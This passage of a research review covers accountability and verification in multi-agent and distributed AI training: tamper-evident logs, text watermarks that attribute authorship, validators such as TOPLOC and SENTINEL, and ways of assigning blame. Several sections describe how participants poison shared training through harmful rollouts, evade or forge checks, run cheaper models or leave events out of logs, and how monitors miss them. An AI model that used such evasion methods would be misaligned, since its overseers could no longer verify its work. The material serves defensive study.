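Backes and colleagues note two limits of CSAR. A dishonest agent can still calculate its own future draws, and might time its decisions to exploit them. A new coin toss for each draw would prevent this but require many more messages. The auditors also learn the agent's internal state, which for a learning agent includes its policy. CSAR doesn't address rounding differences.

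### Shared ledgers for training

A *shared ledger*, such as a blockchain, is a hash-chained log that many computers maintain by agreeing on each new entry. Because all participants consult the same history, none can show different versions of it to different peers. Haeberlen and colleagues started from a similar idea, in which a trusted party relayed every message to every node, but rejected it as unrealistic and expensive.

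Nagar, Tran and Fioretto (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving and Accountable Multi-agent Learning*, use the Ethereum blockchain to train a common model. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain, replaces the central server of federated learning. In each round, it sends the current model to the agents in a fixed order. The agents train on their own data, with added noise to protect the people in those data. Each update has to pass a trustworthiness check before the agent can submit it.

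With 1,000 agents, the method used 10.2 GB of network traffic, while standard federated averaging used 60 GB. Starting a new round for a million parallel training tasks cost about $0.72 on a side chain, a cheaper ledger linked to the main one.

These figures suggest that a ledger's overhead can be acceptable, but they don't show that the ledger keeps out harmful updates. The two-page abstract doesn't explain how the check works and reports no test with dishonest agents. The ledger can prove that an agent submitted a particular update, but not that the agent computed it honestly.

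### What logging costs

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds from Aegis, a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. This includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to the firewall and back, classifying it and applying the rules. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, 95% took no more than 14.7 milliseconds. The firewall also produces signed, hash-chained records, but the test didn't time these separately, so the figures don't show how much delay a tamper-evident log adds.

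Timings for narrower operations are also available for several other designs from 2026, including *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which signs and checks agents' operations, and *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library. The tests used different computers and timed different things, so they give only a rough idea of how much time such operations add.

| Design | What the test timed | Time in microseconds |
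|---|---|---|
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 174 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Creating one signature | 102 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Verifying one signature | 89 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Adding one entry to a hash chain | under 15 |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Protecting one logged event | about 48 |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event in a hash chain | about 22 |

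Even the whole Aegis delay would be less than 0.1% of the ten seconds between a traffic signal's updates. The added time matters more in fast simulations, where an extra 48 microseconds would make a 100-microsecond training step 48% longer. Signing many entries at once, for example by signing the root of a Merkle tree, reduces the added time.

Storage could matter more for agents with short records. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds 512 bytes per event. If 1,000 signals each log a 100-byte record every ten seconds, the records take about 0.9 GB a day and the protection adds about 4.4 GB. A town can afford this too, so cost alone isn't a strong reason to leave ordinary agent logs unprotected.

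### Identifying the author of a text without a log

When someone copies an agent's text into a report or an email, the text loses its connection to the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a hidden statistical mark in the text itself, a method they call *implicit execution tracing* (IET).

In a simplified version, each agent has a secret key that divides all possible next tokens into two equal groups, differently at each position. The agent's software slightly adjusts the model's probabilities so that 60% of its tokens come from the first group instead of 50%. An auditor with the key scores each token +1 if it is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The agent's text then averages 0.2, while other text averages about 0. Over 64 tokens, the average typically varies by 0.125 by chance, so a short passage is weak evidence. Over 640 tokens,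 the variation falls to about 0.04 and the mark is clear.

IET uses finer scores than +1 and −1. The auditor compares the text with every registered agent's key, averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time, and looks for places where the best match changes from one agent to another. In tests with four to six agents running the same language model, IET assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing text-marking methods, adapted for the same task, reached 74% to 84%. The mark did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems.

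Knowing who wrote a passage doesn't establish who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed agents' names from records of failed tasks, used IET to recover them, and had a language model identify the agent responsible. The model was right 22% to 24% of the time, depending on the procedure, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were intact. Without IET it was right at most 4% of the time, but those records had no names to choose from.

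The method assumes that agents cooperate and that the auditor has their keys. It wasn't designed to withstand someone who deliberately removes or forges a mark. Unlike a public key for checking signatures, the key that detects a mark can also create it, so anyone who stole the auditor's keys could write text that appeared to come from any of the agents. Rewriting also weakens the mark. Translating text into Chinese and back reduced the share of correctly assigned tokens by more than five percentage points, as did replacing 10% of the passages with unmarked text.

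IET also recovers only the order in which agents' passages appear, not which agents communicated with each other. A traffic signal that chooses among eight phases produces no text to mark, so its operator still depends on the log.

### False entries and missing events

A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after it has been written. If junction 7's software records a red phase of 110 seconds while the light stays red for 360, the hash chain will protect the false figure. Replay won't reveal the error either, because the witness has only the logged input. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which an investigator could detect only with other evidence, such as reports from nearby stations. For junction 7, that evidence might be the ambulance's location record or footage from another contractor's camera.

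Unlogged events are often harder to detect than rewritten entries. PeerReview's signed acknowledgements cover messages to and from correct nodes, but two dishonest nodes can omit their messages to each other from both logs. The logs also don't record influence that passes through the traffic itself or through an unknown channel.

*Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for enforcing signed permissions on AI agents, includes a plan to measure such gaps. Testers would restart the logging software and interrupt other parts of the system, then compare the log with the tool calls that reached outside services. Any call missing from the log would count as a defect. The paper gives no results yet, and the comparison could reveal a missing entry only if an outside service had observed the action.

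## Central checks on what each participant contributes to training

A tamper-evident log protects dishonest updates as well as honest ones, and a bad update is hard to remove from a shared model. Many systems therefore use a *validator*, a party that checks a contribution before the model learns from it.

A central check on a participant's contribution may support one of three claims: that the participant carried out its assigned computation, that its contribution does no harm, or that the trained model will serve the common objective. Each claim can hold without the others. A hospital may carry out the assigned training exactly and in good faith, but produce a harmful update because its records contain mistakes. A volunteer may secretly run a model that needs less computation than the one specified and still produce a correct answer.

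### Robust averaging

In federated learning, *robust averaging* replaces the mean of participants' proposed changes with the median, or with another rule that a minority of extreme values can't move far. The server can apply it without knowing how participants arrived at their numbers. Suppose five participants propose to change one parameter by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so a single participant has reversed the direction of the change, whereas the median is 1.0.

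The protection depends on an honest majority. If one of the participants that sent 1.0 also switches to −20, the median falls only to 0.9, the lowest honest value. If a third participant also sends −20, the median becomes −20. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier papers on Byzantine participants, which assume that between about 19% and 47% of participants are malicious.

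Robust averaging also ignores honest participants with unusual data. Suppose the fifth participant is a hospital whose patients are much older than average, and it proposes 3.0 instead of −20. The median is still 1.0, and would be the same if the hospital had proposed 300, so the common model learns very little from the hospital's patients. As with client drift, distance from the majority is therefore weak evidence of misconduct.

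In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) raise the same objection for reinforcement learning. Early in training, a model needs the few unusual answers that happen to earn a high reward, and a filter for outliers would discard them. A careful attacker can stay inside the normal range by sending 0.9 every round. Filtering also requires the server to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

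### Recomputing a worker's answers

A validator can repeat a participant's assigned computation to check that the participant did it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter language model on computers around the world. Volunteers' computers, called workers, wrote answers to maths and coding problems. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers earned 0, with an adjustment for length. A trusted group of machines then trained the model on these answers and sent out the new version. Because anyone could volunteer, a worker might run a smaller model to save money and pass off its answers as the large model's.

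To prevent this, each worker has to commit to some of the intermediate numbers it computed. For each token, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. In Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model, the list has 4,096 entries, so storing the hidden states for 32 tokens takes 262 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes by having the worker select the 128 largest entries once every 32 tokens and encode their positions and values as a polynomial.

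With two entries, the polynomial would be a straight line. If position 1 has the value 5 and position 2 has the value 7, both points lie on the line $3 + 2x$. The worker stores 3 and 2 instead of two positions and two values, and the validator can recover each value by substituting its position for $x$.

The validator runs the specified model on the finished answer and compares its own hidden states with the worker's. It can't require an exact match, because different processors round differently. Ong and colleagues compare the largest entries because rounding affects them least. They allow up to 38 of the 128 entries to differ in their *exponent*, the power of two that sets a number's size, and they also limit the differences in the remaining digits.

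The tests left a wide margin around this threshold. When worker and validator used the same model on different hardware or software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the worker had added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even if the instruction was short, such as one to praise tacos. With a different model, at least 125 differed. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that a slight change to the prompt or a little extra training would be much harder to detect.

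Checking is faster than generating because the validator already has the whole answer. A worker generates a 4,000-token answer one token at a time, and its processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The validator can process all 4,000 tokens in one pass. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation, and that preparing the proofs slowed the workers by only about 1%. A full cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one existing method would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

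A TOPLOC proof shows that the large model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A worker could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to obtain the right hidden states. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks the probability that the large model gives to each token in the answer. Text from a smaller model contains too many tokens to which the large model gives a probability near zero.

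Its validators also check for other ways workers might save effort. A worker might choose easy problems, so a formula selects them based on the worker's address, the training step and the worker's number of submissions, and the validator can repeat the selection. To prevent workers from cutting answers short, each answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gives a probability above 0.1.

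The check on rewards is weaker. The values that workers report must lie within fixed bounds, but this check alone wouldn't catch a worker that reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

### How often to check

Validators can save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. Suppose they check each batch with a probability of 5%. If a worker submits 50 false batches, the chance that all of them escape is

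$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

so persistent cheating will probably come to light. But a worker might still find one false batch worth the risk. Let $g$ be what it gains from a false batch that escapes, and $P$ the penalty if a check catches it. If a caught worker gains nothing from the batch, cheating loses money on average when

$$0.05\,P > 0.95\,g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > 19g$$

At a check rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 99 times the gain. The worker must not know in advance which batches the validators will check, or it could do honest work only on those.

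INTELLECT-2 expels workers whose files are rejected and penalises them by "slashing", which usually means they lose a deposit. The deposit matters because expulsion alone has little effect on a volunteer who can rejoin under a new address.

High penalties also make false alarms expensive. An honest worker that submits 1,000 batches can expect about 50 checks. If the checks wrongly rejected one in 1,000 honest batches, the worker would have about a 5% chance of losing its deposit. Ong and colleagues found no false rejections, but they note that somebody could search for prompts that make honest work more likely to fail the check.

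Checking random batches deters workers who want to save money much better than it deters workers who want to damage the model. At a check rate of 5%, a worker that cheats on every batch gets an average of 19 through before a check catches it, and by then the model has already trained on them. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for their setting because some attacks can do damage within a few training steps.

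### Repeating a check after an incident

A validator may be unreliable, so an investigator may want to repeat some of its checks later. INTELLECT-2 records workers' contributions on a shared ledger, which helps to establish who submitted what. But repeating a TOPLOC check also requires the version of the model that the worker was supposed to use, and the servers that distribute the model keep only its last five versions. Unless the trainer has archived the older ones, nobody can repeat a check from the previous month.

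The grail system divides the work in a similar way, with "miners" who generate the rollouts, validators who verify them and a central trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) describe its rollout proof in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. For every token, the proof reduces the 32 largest hidden-state entries to four bytes, with tolerances for different hardware. It takes 128 bytes per 32 tokens, about half of TOPLOC's 258, and covers every token, while TOPLOC samples one in 32. The paper gives no detection rates, so the evidence for TOPLOC is stronger.

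Their main contribution is a way to keep old versions in much less storage. About 99% of a model's parameters don't change from one training step to the next at the precision the miners use. The trainer can therefore send a patch containing only the changed values, and the miners use it to rebuild the new version exactly. For a model with seven billion parameters, the average patch was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model.

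Miahi and Belilovsky use the patches to save bandwidth, but an archive could also store them. The trainer and miners synchronise about every six minutes, or 240 times a day. Saving a full copy each time would take about 3.4 TB a day, while saving patches would take about 26 GB plus an occasional full copy as a starting point. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason for failing to keep the policy that produced a disputed rollout.

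### Harmful answers that earn full marks

An attacker's rollout can still earn the highest reward. Blagoev and colleagues tested this in a setting without a central trainer, where each participant has its own model, shares its answers with everyone and trains on all the shared answers.

The participants used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which INTELLECT-2 also uses in a modified form. In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

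$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

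Giving every token in an answer the same advantage is a weakness. The reward depends on the format and the final result, so training also reinforces anything else a correct answer contains.

Participants can divide the work of answering prompts in two ways. In the *vertical* arrangement, each participant takes different prompts and writes the whole group of answers to each. In the *horizontal* arrangement, all participants answer the same prompts and each writes part of every group. For example, four participants might have 32 prompts that each need 12 answers. Each participant would write all 12 answers to eight prompts in the vertical arrangement, or three answers to each of the 32 prompts in the horizontal one.

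In most of the experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues ran each test five times for 100 rounds of training, and measured how often the honest participants' models picked up the unwanted behaviour. They also tested two defences. A *token check* rejects an answer unless each of its tokens is among the receiving model's 50 most probable tokens at that point. A *judge* is a separate language model, with 14 billion parameters, that reads each answer and cancels the answer's reward if it detects something malicious.

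| Unwanted behaviour | Arrangement | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | Vertical | About 90% of answers | Failed | Worked only after round 50 |
| Use of an attacker's code library | Horizontal | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

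The vertical arrangement is more vulnerable than the horizontal one when there are few attackers. In the vertical arrangement, an attacker controls every answer to its own prompts, so the false sum spread almost as well when a smaller share of participants was malicious. In the horizontal arrangement, attacks failed when that share was very small.

The token check requires all participants to have the same model. It missed the false sum, probably because the wrong digit was still among the 50 most probable tokens. Neither defence could stop the long answers, which were correct and could have come from an honest model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task.

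The judge also rejected many correct solutions. It accepted 3.75% of answers with the irrelevant phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but only 74.75% of correct solutions from a standard set of maths problems. When it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 95% of the correct solutions but also 86% of answers with the phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the correct solutions but also 37% of answers with the phrase.

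A rejection by the judge is weak evidence against a participant. Suppose a quarter of all answers contain the phrase and the rest are as good as the standard solutions. The judge would correctly reject about 24% of all answers and wrongly reject another 19%, so about 44% of the rejected answers would be honest. The filter still works well for training, since only about 1.6% of the accepted answers would contain the phrase. But a town or company shouldn't expel a participant because of a few rejections.

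Replaying each answer exactly would give better evidence, but all participants would need to have the same model, publish their random seeds and use software that gives identical results on every machine. Blagoev and colleagues argue that no altered answer could then pass the check, although they didn't build such a system. Requiring the same model would exclude participants who want to train different ones.

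### Comparing layers with their recent behaviour

When a model is too large for one participant's computer, *pipeline parallelism* can split its layers among several participants. Each participant passes its results (*activations*) to whoever holds the next layers, and corrections (*gradients*) later travel back the other way. The fast check from INTELLECT-2 doesn't help much here because training already processes all the tokens of a text at once, so repeating a participant's work takes about as long as doing it the first time.

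Dolatabadi and colleagues instead compare each participant with what is normal for its layers. Several participants hold copies of the same layers and work on different data. Trusted verifiers sit between the layers and keep a moving average of what passes through:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average signal from all participants with the same layers at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the moving average changes. For example, with $\beta = 0.9$, an old moving average of 2.0 and new signals averaging 2.4 give a new moving average of 2.04. One step of false signals therefore can't shift it far. When the researchers compared participants only with the current average, just 23% of those they flagged in one test were malicious.

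The verifier measures how far each participant's signal lies from the moving average and compares this distance with recent ones. Suppose a quarter of recent distances were below 0.8, half below 1.0 and three quarters below 1.2. The middle half then spans 0.4. A standard statistical rule flags any distance more than 1.5 times this span from the middle value, which in this example means any distance above 1.6 or below 0.4. SENTINEL applies the rule to four measures of distance and adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. Five violations usually lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

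Bad activations also make the later layers' results look wrong, which could put the blame on honest participants. A verifier that flags a participant therefore warns later verifiers, which attribute any further anomalies in that batch to the earlier fault. Few other training checks trace a fault to its source in this way while training is running.

The method needs an initial period of training with only honest participants, so that the verifiers can learn what is normal. In the main experiments, this period was the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that owners usually begin training on their own machines and let the public join later. This is a reasonable assumption for a company with a single model, but independent organisations that start together may have no participant that all of them trust. The method also assumes honest verifiers, honest holders of the first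 and last layers, and an honest majority at every other stage.

The table gives results from three tests. *Precision* is the share of flagged participants that were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious participants that the verifiers flagged. The loss measures the model's errors in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Loss under attack, with SENTINEL | Loss without an attack |
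|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed attacks, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion parameters | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |
| Reversed signs in 1% of gradient values, 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 3.990 | 3.821 |

Without verification, the worst attacks on the smaller model raised the loss above 11, so SENTINEL clearly protects training from collapse. It is less reliable at identifying who was responsible. In the test on the smaller model, about one in six of the participants it flagged was honest. In a test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught every participant that sent outdated activations, but 62.5% of those it flagged were honest.

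Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that attackers who stay below the threshold can move the trained model only a limited distance from a good solution. The modest rise in loss in the third test is consistent with this result. But the average loss is little help in detecting a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave backdoors outside the scope of their method.

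Full duplication gives every piece of work to two participants instead of relying on statistics. Dolatabadi and colleagues say it catches every attack, but it would halve training speed because half of the participants would only repeat the others' work. SENTINEL runs at full speed and caught 87% of malicious participants in a test on the same data.

Duplication is also imperfect evidence. If two results differ, at least one is wrong, but finding out which requires a third participant or a trusted machine. If a quarter of participants are malicious and pairs are random, both members will be malicious in about one pair in 16, and they could agree on a false result. A system could limit the extra computation by using SENTINEL on all the work and duplicating only what it flags, so that an honest participant wouldn't be excluded on statistical evidence alone.

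### Honest training with a poor result

INTELLECT-2 also shows that training on verified contributions can miss part of its objective. The trainer rewarded answers for keeping to a length stated in the prompt, but the model didn't learn to do this reliably during the run. Its score on a maths contest rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Both differences are small. Jaghouar and colleagues think the fall probably came from training only on maths and coding problems. No check on the workers could have found a cause of this kind, because the trainer had chosen the problems.

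Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents would also pass any check that repeated their updates. To find out whether a model or group of agents serves the common objective, somebody has to test its behaviour directly against that objective.

The trainer's work also needs checking. Workers in INTELLECT-2 confirm that they have downloaded the right version of the model by comparing its fingerprint with the one the trainer published. The paper describes no check that the trainer produced this version from the accepted rollouts. To check this, an outside auditor would need the rollouts, the reward function, the training code and the successive versions of the model, most of which the trainer holds.

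## Dividing responsibility among agents

Even a complete and accurate record does not settle how much each agent contributed to a harm that took several of them to cause. Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists have developed several ways to quantify each agent's contribution. These methods can give different results for the same accident, so an auditor has to choose one that suits the purpose.

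### One delay, two sets of numbers

Suppose an ambulance can leave a side street through junction 7, or take a detour through junction 8 and then junction 9. It will be late if junction 7 stays red and at least one of the other two does too. One evening all three stay red.

An action is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is one of the basic tests of causation in law. A green light at junction 7 would have let the ambulance through, so the red light there is a but-for cause of the delay. A green light at only one of junctions 8 and 9 would not have helped, because the other junction would still have blocked the detour. Neither red light is therefore a but-for cause, even though together they closed the detour.

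Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also apply the but-for test to sets of actions. The red lights at junctions 8 and 9 are together a but-for cause of the delay, because changing both would have averted it but changing either one alone would not have.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility* that captures such cases. For each agent, one counts the smallest number $k$ of other actions that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent's action. The degree is then

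$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

or 0 if no such changes exist. The delay already depends on junction 7, so $k = 0$ and its degree is 1. For junction 8, junction 9 would first have to switch to green, so $k = 1$ and the degree is 1/2. Junction 9 also gets 1/2. If the detour had ten junctions, all at red, each would get only 1/10, so an agent's degree falls as more agents make the same mistake.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains, instead starts with the total blame and divides it among the junctions. If the junctions switched to green one at a time in a given order, the one whose switch let the ambulance through would take all the blame for that order. Each junction's share is its average blame over all possible orders.

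| Order of switching to green | Switch that lets the ambulance through |
|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | Junction 7 |
| 7, 9, 8 | Junction 7 |
| 8, 7, 9 | Junction 7 |
| 9, 7, 8 | Junction 7 |
| 8, 9, 7 | Junction 9 |
| 9, 8, 7 | Junction 8 |

Junction 7 takes the blame in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The other two get 1/6 each.

The Shapley shares always add up to 1 because exactly one switch in each order lets the ambulance through. The degrees add up to 2 in this case because they count the same delay more than once. Junction 7 could have prevented the whole delay alone, and so could junctions 8 and 9 together.

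An insurer dividing a 60,000-euro claim needs shares that add up to the total, and the Shapley value would give 40,000, 10,000 and 10,000. An engineer deciding what to repair would learn more from the degrees of responsibility, which show that one change at junction 7 is enough, while the detour needs two changes.

### Fair rules that conflict

In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the average performance of a group of agents. Let $\Delta_S$ be the amount by which the agents in set $S$ could have improved the group's expected reward if they had chosen their best policies while the others kept theirs. With $n$ agents, the blame for agent $i$ is

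$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}} - \Delta_S\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. In each order, the improvements add up to what the whole group could have gained, so the total blame equals the total loss.

They compare several such rules by the properties that each satisfies, and prove that no rule can have all of the following:

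- *Efficiency*: the blame adds up to the total loss.
- *Symmetry*: agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- *Invariance*: an agent gets no blame if changing its policy would never have helped, whatever the others did.
- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that serves the group at least as well, if the others' policies stay the same.

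The Shapley value satisfies the first three but not the last. Suppose junctions 7 and 8 could save the town 10 minutes of delay if both adopted a new timing plan, but junction 7 keeps its old one. If junction 8 adopts the new plan alone, the town saves nothing. Junction 8 also has a fallback plan that saves 4 minutes whatever junction 7 does.

If junction 8 tries the new plan alone, the town loses the full 10 minutes. Junction 7 could have saved all 10 by joining in, and junction 8 could have saved 4 by using the fallback. Junction 8's contribution is 4 when it changes first and 0 when it changes second, so its Shapley blame is the average of the two, 2, and junction 7's is 8. If junction 8 uses the fallback, the town loses only 6 minutes. Neither junction can then improve the result alone, so each gets a blame of 3. Choosing the fallback therefore saves the town 4 minutes but raises junction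 8's blame from 2 to 3.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also examine *marginal contribution*, which blames each agent for whatever it could have saved on its own. They propose a further rule, *average participation*. It considers every possible group of agents, divides what the group could have saved equally among those of its members whose policies matter, and averages the results over all groups. The rules give these results for the two junctions:

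| Rule | Junction 8's blame: new plan alone | Junction 8's blame: fallback | Total blame: new plan alone (10 minutes lost) | Total blame: fallback (6 minutes lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Average participation | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Marginal contribution lowers junction 8's blame when it switches to the better choice, but before the switch it assigns more blame than there was delay, and afterwards it assigns none. Average participation never assigns more blame than there was loss, and it lowers an agent's blame for switching to a better choice as long as the switch doesn't change which agents matter. It does this by leaving part of the loss unassigned.

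The *Banzhaf index*, another well-known rule, can also assign too much blame. An agent's blame is the fraction of possible groups of other agents whose switch to green would leave the result depending on that agent. For junction 7 in the ambulance case, three of the four possible groups meet this condition, so its blame is 3/4. Junctions 8 and 9 get 1/4 each, and the total is 5/4.

The conflict also appeared in an experiment in which one agent moved an object across a grid and a second agent could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent did not receive its lowest blame when it acted on a correct model of its partner. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a fixed loss after the event, but it is a poor training reward because agents trained to minimise their Shapley blame might learn not to compensate for others' mistakes.

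Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a rule for cases where the investigator is uncertain about the agents' policies. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person. Under this rule, no agent should get more blame just because the investigator doesn't know the policies. For example, if the surviving data fit several versions of junction 7's policy, and its blame would be between 2 and 5 minutes depending on the version, the investigator should assign it 2 minutes.

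In tests, using a single best guess at the agents' policies usually assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty about those policies. The cautious method never assigned an agent too much blame, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew. Such uncertainty would often arise with learning agents, because they overwrite their old policies.

### Actions that respond to other actions

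A rule based on average performance doesn't identify the actions that caused a particular accident. Finding them is difficult when agents respond to each other, because if one action had been different, later ones would have been different too.

The 2022 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrates this with a story. A bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The antidote would have worked only in the same drink as the poison.

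Halpern and Pearl's influential definition of an actual cause allows an investigator to change one action while holding others fixed. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine, killing the victim. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote there saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

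Their own definition starts with a smallest set of changes that would have averted the outcome, then compares what each agent knew when it acted with what it would have known after those changes. An agent's action is part of the cause if its information would have been the same. Otherwise, the action is only a condition under which the cause operates. In the poisoning example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the poisoning is the only cause.

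The degree of responsibility needs a correction too. Suppose the assassin has two chances to poison the water, takes the first, and would have used the second if the first had passed. To save the victim, an investigator has to change the first action and prevent the second. Because this involves two actions, the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin without a backup plan would get 1, so the more determined killer appears less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by not counting an agent's own backup actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

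The definitions were tested on a card game in which two agents played as a team against two opponents. One game of five rounds ended in a 0–0 draw. The search found 19 minimal changes to the agents' play that would have won it, so even a short game's result can have many possible causes. In games where the agents took 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually listed as causes two or more actions that should have been conditions under the new definition. The but-for test usually listed three or more such actions.

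Correcting these labels changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the method combined the causes. Two honest auditors could therefore reach very different verdicts on the same record if they hadn't agreed on a definition beforehand. The experiment doesn't prove that the new definition is right, because it used that definition as the standard.

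### Searching with limited computing time

Finding the smallest set of changes can take far too long. Suppose ten traffic signals each choose one of eight phases every ten seconds. Together they make 3,600 choices in an hour, and there are about 317 million ways to change two of them.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search that works within a fixed computing budget. It picks a moment, an agent and an alternative action, simulates what would have followed, and then either stops or adds another change. If a set of changes averts the outcome, the search doesn't need to examine larger sets that include those changes, since they can't be minimal. It also spends more time on changes that have looked promising so far.

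In a version of the card game euchre with ten cards per player, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within about 420,000 simulated steps, while checking every possibility could take more than 10 billion. Both searches considered at most four changed actions at a time, so the comparison doesn't cover failures that would have needed more changes.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that even an unlimited search can't recover the exact degrees of responsibility when the record fits too many possible histories. Simulating what would have happened depends on the random draws in the original game, which are often unknown in practice. They therefore generated ten sets of draws that fitted each recorded game and averaged the resulting degrees. In more than three-quarters of the runs, neither agent's degree was wrong by more than 0.25, though an error of that size could turn a degree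 of 1/2 into 3/4. Keeping the random seeds would avoid this problem and add very little overhead.

### Asking a language model to name the culprit

Another method, which takes less computation, is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark that tests this on 184 logs of failed tasks by groups of language-model agents. A method has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods in the original tests named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

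Du and Chen later repeated the test with an open language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The model named the right agent most often, in 51.1% of cases, when it went through the log one step at a time, and the right step most often, in 33.7% of cases, when it narrowed the log down by repeated halving. The step result is clearly better than the original, but an investigator relying on it would still look at the wrong step about two times in three.

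The benchmark also labels only one culprit per log. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent with a duty to check or coordinate the others stayed silent during the decisive error but was not labelled the culprit. In the ambulance case, a method that had to choose one junction would name junction 7 and omit the blocked detour.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen designed Audita to give graded verdicts from evidence that the accused parties can check. Each message an agent sends contains its author, its content, its intended effect, the earlier messages that prompted it, and the author's signature. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier message and seals the log at intervals with a hash chain so that no single party can rewrite it.

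After an accident, the operator states the harm as a condition on the record, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations backwards from the harm to find every message that led to it.

Audita then tests whether each command took effect. Suppose a robot receives a dangerous order, but a supervisor halts it before it moves, and a later order from someone else causes an accident. Audita drops the first order from the list of causes because it had no effect on the accident. The test also separates cases that look the same in an ordinary transcript. If two agents both tell a robot to speed up, but the second command never reaches the motor, only the first agent's command can have caused a collision.

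Audita grades the remaining causes with a form of the Chockler–Halpern degree:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

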